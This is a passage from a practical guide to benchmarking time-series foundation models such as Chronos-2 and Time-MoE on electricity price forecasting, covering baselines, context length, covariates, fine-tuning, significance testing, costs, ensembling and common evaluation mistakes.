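- Seasonal naive, in one version that copies the previous day and another that copies the previous week. She keeps whichever does better in the validation period.
- A seasonal statistical model. MSTL did well on hourly prices, and AutoETS suits monthly data.
- A small linear model, such as 24 ridge regressions that each predict one hour from the last 168 prices. That makes about 4,000 weights, which a laptop can fit in seconds.
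- The field's own standard model. For electricity prices this is LEAR, for share volatility Log-HAR, and for rivers an LSTM trained on many catchments.

If Chronos-2 beats seasonal naive and MSTL but not the linear model, its advantage may come only from following the latest price level. If Chronos-2 gets a wind forecast as input, the linear model and LEAR should get the same one.

### Find the best context length for each model

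A longer context often helps. In *This Time is Different*, the Toto team gave all the pretrained models 2,048 past values, because the models had generally been less accurate with 512 in preliminary tests. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) compared contexts of 6, 12 and 24 hours for day-ahead forecasts. More history improved the solar and wind forecasts, and the large Moirai's normalised error on wind fell from 4.76% to 4.17%. For electricity demand, going beyond 12 hours made little difference.

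More history can also make forecasts worse. In *FAiT* (2026), PatchTST and iTransformer improved on hourly data from an electricity transformer up to a moderate context length, then got noticeably worse at 512 steps. The best length also varies between models on the same data. When Brini forecast volatility a day and a week ahead, TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-MoE did best with the full 1,000 days, while Sundial did best with about 512.

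Brini scored every context length on the same dates. A longer context uses up more of the record before the first forecast, so without shared dates the lengths would be scored on different sets of days and the comparison would mean little.

The manager could try 504, 2,016 and 8,064 past prices, which are 3, 12 and 48 weeks. The longest just fits within the 8,192 values that Chronos-2 accepts. She should use the validation period to choose the length, both for the model and for its rivals. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which introduced PatchTST, reran three competing networks at six context lengths and kept the best result for each task, because the default length might have understated their accuracy. For a regression such as LEAR, the equivalent choice is how many past days to fit it on.

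### Add covariates that she would have had at the time

The manager should start with past prices alone, then add forecasts of wind, solar output and demand one at a time, keeping each only if it lowers the error in the validation period. She needs the forecasts published by 10:00 each morning, and suppliers do not always archive them. If she can't get one of them, she should leave it out of the test rather than substitute measured values.

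The Chronos-2 software takes one table of past prices and covariates and another of tomorrow's values for the covariates known in advance. It treats a covariate that appears only in the first table as past-only. Amazon's example code on the model card deletes the actual prices from the second table before forecasting.

The manager can also check how the model responds to a covariate by changing the covariate's future values. Ansari and colleagues did this with a retailer's promotions. With no promotions planned, the sales forecast settled at its lower baseline, and with heavy promotions it moved to the upper end. Promotions every day, a pattern absent from the past data, produced a high sales forecast with a much wider range. If she replaces a forecast of windy weather with one of still weather and the price forecast hardly moves, the covariate is contributing little.

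### When and how to fine-tune

Fine-tuning is most promising when there is a lot of data and the zero-shot model is clearly behind the best competing method. Both were true of the German rivers, where fine-tuning closed the gap. It also enabled Chronos-2 to continue exponential growth, but it failed on share returns despite millions of observations, so the only way to know whether it helps on your series is to test it. A single short series is the riskiest case. When Pineda Arango and colleagues trained all the weights of ChronosX on mostly small real datasets, the error rose above that of the model without fine-tuning.

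The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, a weight moves by at most about the learning rate per step. In the Chronos paper, Ansari and colleagues started at 0.001 and lowered the rate linearly to zero over 1,000 steps, which limits the total movement of any weight to about 0.5. For the river study, the same group trained Chronos-2 at 0.0001 for 10,000 steps, which limits the total movement to about 1. Most weights move much less because successive steps partly cancel out.

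For Chronos-2, the manager could try learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001 for up to 1,000 steps, measuring the validation error every 100 steps. The training error usually keeps falling, while the validation error falls and then starts to rise as the model fits noise in the training data. She keeps the version with the lowest validation error. She can then repeat the training with the same settings on all the data up to November 2025, so that the model also learns from the latest three months.

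Full fine-tuning adjusts all 120 million weights. Adapter training freezes them and trains a small addition. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, the software replaces a weight matrix W with

W + A × B

where A and B are thin matrices. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. If A is 768 × 8 and B is 8 × 768, the addition contains 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. An adapter has less room to fit the accidents of a short series, but it also can't change the model as much. Ansari and colleagues mention LoRA as an option for Chronos, but their experiment did not compare it with full fine-tuning. An adapter is the safer first choice for one factory's prices, and full training for hundreds of related series.

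If the median forecasts are good and only the ranges are wrong, conformal calibration may be enough. For each past day, the manager records how far the price fell outside the 80% range. If the price fell inside, she records its distance from the nearer end as a negative number. If the 80th percentile of these numbers is 6 euros, she widens the range by 6 euros at each end. If it is −4 euros, she narrows the range by 4 euros at each end. A zero-shot model needs no training data, so she can use all her past prices for calibration.

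### What fine-tuning achieved for Chronos

Ansari and colleagues fine-tuned the 46-million-parameter version of Chronos-T5 separately on each of the 27 datasets in Benchmark II, using the same settings for all of them. Before fine-tuning, it did worse on both scores than the largest Chronos model and the best networks trained on the task. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, it ranked first on average, ahead of the larger zero-shot versions and every network trained on the task.

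The larger versions were more accurate before fine-tuning, so they might have gained even more from it. But the networks that the tuned model beat used default settings and trained for at most four hours. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning a pretrained model beats training an off-the-shelf network, and weaker evidence that it beats a network that an expert has tuned.

### Time-MoE's gains, and how much history its rivals had

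Shi and colleagues fine-tuned all three sizes of Time-MoE for one epoch (one pass through the training data) on each of their six benchmark datasets. The table gives the averages over all datasets and horizons.

| Model | MSE, zero-shot | MSE, fine-tuned | MAE, zero-shot | MAE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.336 | 0.306 | 0.384 | 0.362 |
| Large | 0.336 | 0.304 | 0.380 | 0.359 |
| Ultra (not released) | 0.322 | 0.301 | 0.372 | 0.358 |

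Fine-tuning lowered Ultra's MSE by 7% and that of the two downloadable models by 9 to 10%, which removed nearly all of Ultra's advantage. On the weather data, the smallest tuned model beat the largest, with an MSE of 0.236 against 0.250.

When copying this recipe, it is better to count training steps than epochs, because the length of an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. One of the hourly transformer datasets has about 8,500 starting points in each of seven series, or roughly 60,000 training examples. The temperature dataset has 1,000 series and about 12 million examples, so one epoch on it is about 200 times as much training.

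Shi and colleagues report that the tuned models had a 24% lower MSE on average than networks trained from scratch on the same data, but that average includes some weak networks. TimeMixer had the lowest MAE of those networks, at 0.375. The tuned Large model's MAE was only 4% lower than TimeMixer's, and without tuning it was slightly higher.

The trained networks probably also had much less history to forecast from than Time-MoE. Shi and colleagues copied the networks' scores, except those on the temperature data, from the paper that introduced iTransformer. *Kairos* (2025), which presents another pretrained model, gives iTransformer's published context as 96 steps, and the other copied scores probably come from the same set-up. Time-MoE had 512 to 3,072 past values in its zero-shot tests, between 5 and 32 times as many. PatchTST and DLinear normally use 336, according to *Enhancing Multivariate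 Time Series Forecasting with Global Temporal Retrieval* (2026).

The Kairos team made a fairer comparison by running each trained model at both its published context length and 2,048 steps, then keeping the better result. Shi and colleagues did not report such a test, so it is unclear how much of Time-MoE's lead comes from the extra history. The share could be small, since longer contexts do not always help these models.

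### Could the lead be chance?

Suppose Chronos-2 turns out to be slightly better than LEAR on the manager's prices. The numbers in this example are invented. Each day she subtracts Chronos-2's mean absolute error from LEAR's, and the differences average 0.4 euros with a standard deviation of 2.0. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

- over 60 days, 0.4 ÷ (2.0 ÷ √60) = 0.4 ÷ 0.258 = 1.55;
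- over 365 days, 0.4 ÷ (2.0 ÷ √365) = 0.4 ÷ 0.105 = 3.8.

If the models were equally good, chance would produce a statistic of 1.55 or more about 6% of the time, so the one-sided p-value after two months is 0.06, which is inconclusive. The same lead over a year gives a statistic of 3.8 and a p-value below 0.0001, which is convincing.

These figures treat the days as independent. To allow for errors that persist from one day to the next, the full test replaces the variance with

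V = γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + ...

where γ₀ is the ordinary variance, here 4, and γₖ is the covariance between differences that are k days apart. The standard error becomes √(V ÷ n) for n days. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 from one day to the next, 0.25 over two days, and so on, halving each time. The correlations add up to 1, so V = 4 × (1 + 2) = 12.

| | 60 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic, independent days | 1.55 | 3.8 |
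| One-sided p-value | 0.06 | below 0.0001 |
| Statistic, correlated days | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.19 | 0.014 |

The year-long result is still statistically significant after the correction, but the evidence is much weaker. The manager would need about 68 independent days, or 203 correlated ones, to reach a p-value of 0.05. Most statistical software can estimate the correction from the data.

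A one-sided test is fair only if she decided beforehand which model she expected to win. Otherwise she should double the p-values. She should also run the test only on the settings she chose in the validation period. If she tried 20 versions on the test year, about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if none was better than LEAR.

### Compare the costs

Chronos-2 forecasts 100 series in under a second on a mid-range GPU. Ansari and colleagues report that it is 50 times faster than CatBoost and 1,000 times faster than TFT when training and tuning time are included. Their median times per task are 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2, 29.3 for CatBoost and 827 for TFT, which make it about 37 and 1,030 times faster. LightGBM, another decision-tree method, took 3 seconds and had a point skill score on fev-bench of 21.7%, close to CatBoost's 23.7%.

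Speed hardly matters to a factory with one price series, since even TFT's 14 minutes can easily run overnight, but it does matter to a retailer with a million products. At 0.8 seconds per 100 series, forecasting all of them takes about 2.2 hours on one GPU. Amazon's model card lists more than 300 series a second, which would cut that to less than an hour. Speed depends on context length, among other things, so the retailer would need to time the model on its own data.

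Chronos-2's speed advantage also shrinks if a company doesn't retrain TFT for every forecast. If nearly all of TFT's 827 seconds were training and the company retrained once a month, TFT would average about 28 seconds per daily forecast, or 35 times as long as Chronos-2. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 would add training time. For decisions that need an answer within milliseconds, a simple statistical model may be better, because it can update its forecast with each new value, whereas Chronos-2 has to process the whole context again.

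For most organisations, staff time is the larger cost. Someone has to build a specialised price model, retrain it and notice when it breaks. Zero-shot Chronos-2 removes most of that work, but someone still has to collect the wind and demand forecasts and check the results.

### Average the general and the specialised model

The manager does not have to choose only one model. Two forecasts with the same typical error usually have a more accurate average, provided their errors are not identical. If the errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the error of a half-and-half average has the standard deviation

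√(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ 2

If two models each have a typical error of 10 euros and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the error to 9.5 euros, a gain of 5%. At a correlation of 0.95, the gain is only about 1%. If the second model's typical error is 14 euros and the correlation is 0.8, the averaged forecast has an error of 11.4 euros, which is worse than the 10 euros of the better model alone. At that correlation, averaging helps only if the weaker model's error is no more than about 11% higher than the better model's.

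Results on real data fit this pattern. On electricity prices, the errors of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR differed by only 2%, and Pan and Ezzat's average of the two was 4.5% more accurate than Chronos-2 alone. Brini gained about 2% over Log-HAR by averaging it with TTM. Lee and colleagues found that weights based on recent errors are safer than equal weights when the gap between the models is larger or changes over time. Ansari and colleagues also suggest stacking, in which a further model learns from past forecasts how to combine Chronos with light models that handle covariates well, such as LightGBM.

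Averaging can also produce very poor forecasts. The Chronos-2 paper by Ansari and colleagues includes an ensemble of statistical methods, and the table compares the ensemble's point skill scores with those of three individual methods.

| Benchmark | Ensemble | AutoARIMA | AutoTheta | AutoETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fev-bench | 15.7% | 11.2% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| GIFT-Eval | −52.6% | −7.4% | −9.0% | −21.2% |

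On GIFT-Eval, the ensemble has the best win rate of the four but by far the worst skill score. It was usually the most accurate but must have been extremely wrong on a few tasks, probably because one method's forecast was so far off that it distorted the average. A simple safeguard is to discard any forecast far outside the range of past values before averaging. The manager should set that limit in the validation period, wide enough to allow for real price spikes.

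### Common mistakes and how they show

| Mistake | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| The test period overlaps the model's training data | The model's error rises on dates after its release, while seasonal naive's does not |
| Measured weather stands in for the weather forecast | Live errors are well above the test errors, most of all on days when the weather forecast was wrong |
| Seasonal naive copies yesterday in a series with a weekly cycle | Most of the model's lead comes from Saturdays and Mondays |
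| The rivals run with default settings or a short context | A rival's error falls sharply when its context length changes |
| The settings come from the test period | The lead shrinks or disappears in the following months |
| The test has only one start date | The ranking changes when the start moves by a week |
| Fine-tuning runs for too long | The training error keeps falling while the validation error rises |
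| The user passes raw values to Time-MoE without scaling them | Forecasts are reasonable for series that vary around zero and wild for the rest |
| Gaps in the data become zeros | Forecasts dip at the hours where the gaps were |
| The clocks change and the data gain or lose an hour | Forecasts run an hour early or late for a while, with the largest errors at the morning and evening peaks |

The last two are easy to prevent with Chronos-2. It accepts missing values, so there is no need to fill them in. It also assumes evenly spaced data, so the manager should keep her prices in an hourly series with no repeated or skipped hours and score the forecasts for the two clock-change days separately.

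Average scores can hide several of these mistakes. For each model, the manager should plot the forecasts against the actual prices for the ten days with the largest errors. A one-hour shift, a false dip or a runaway forecast is obvious in a plot but takes much longer to find in a table of scores.
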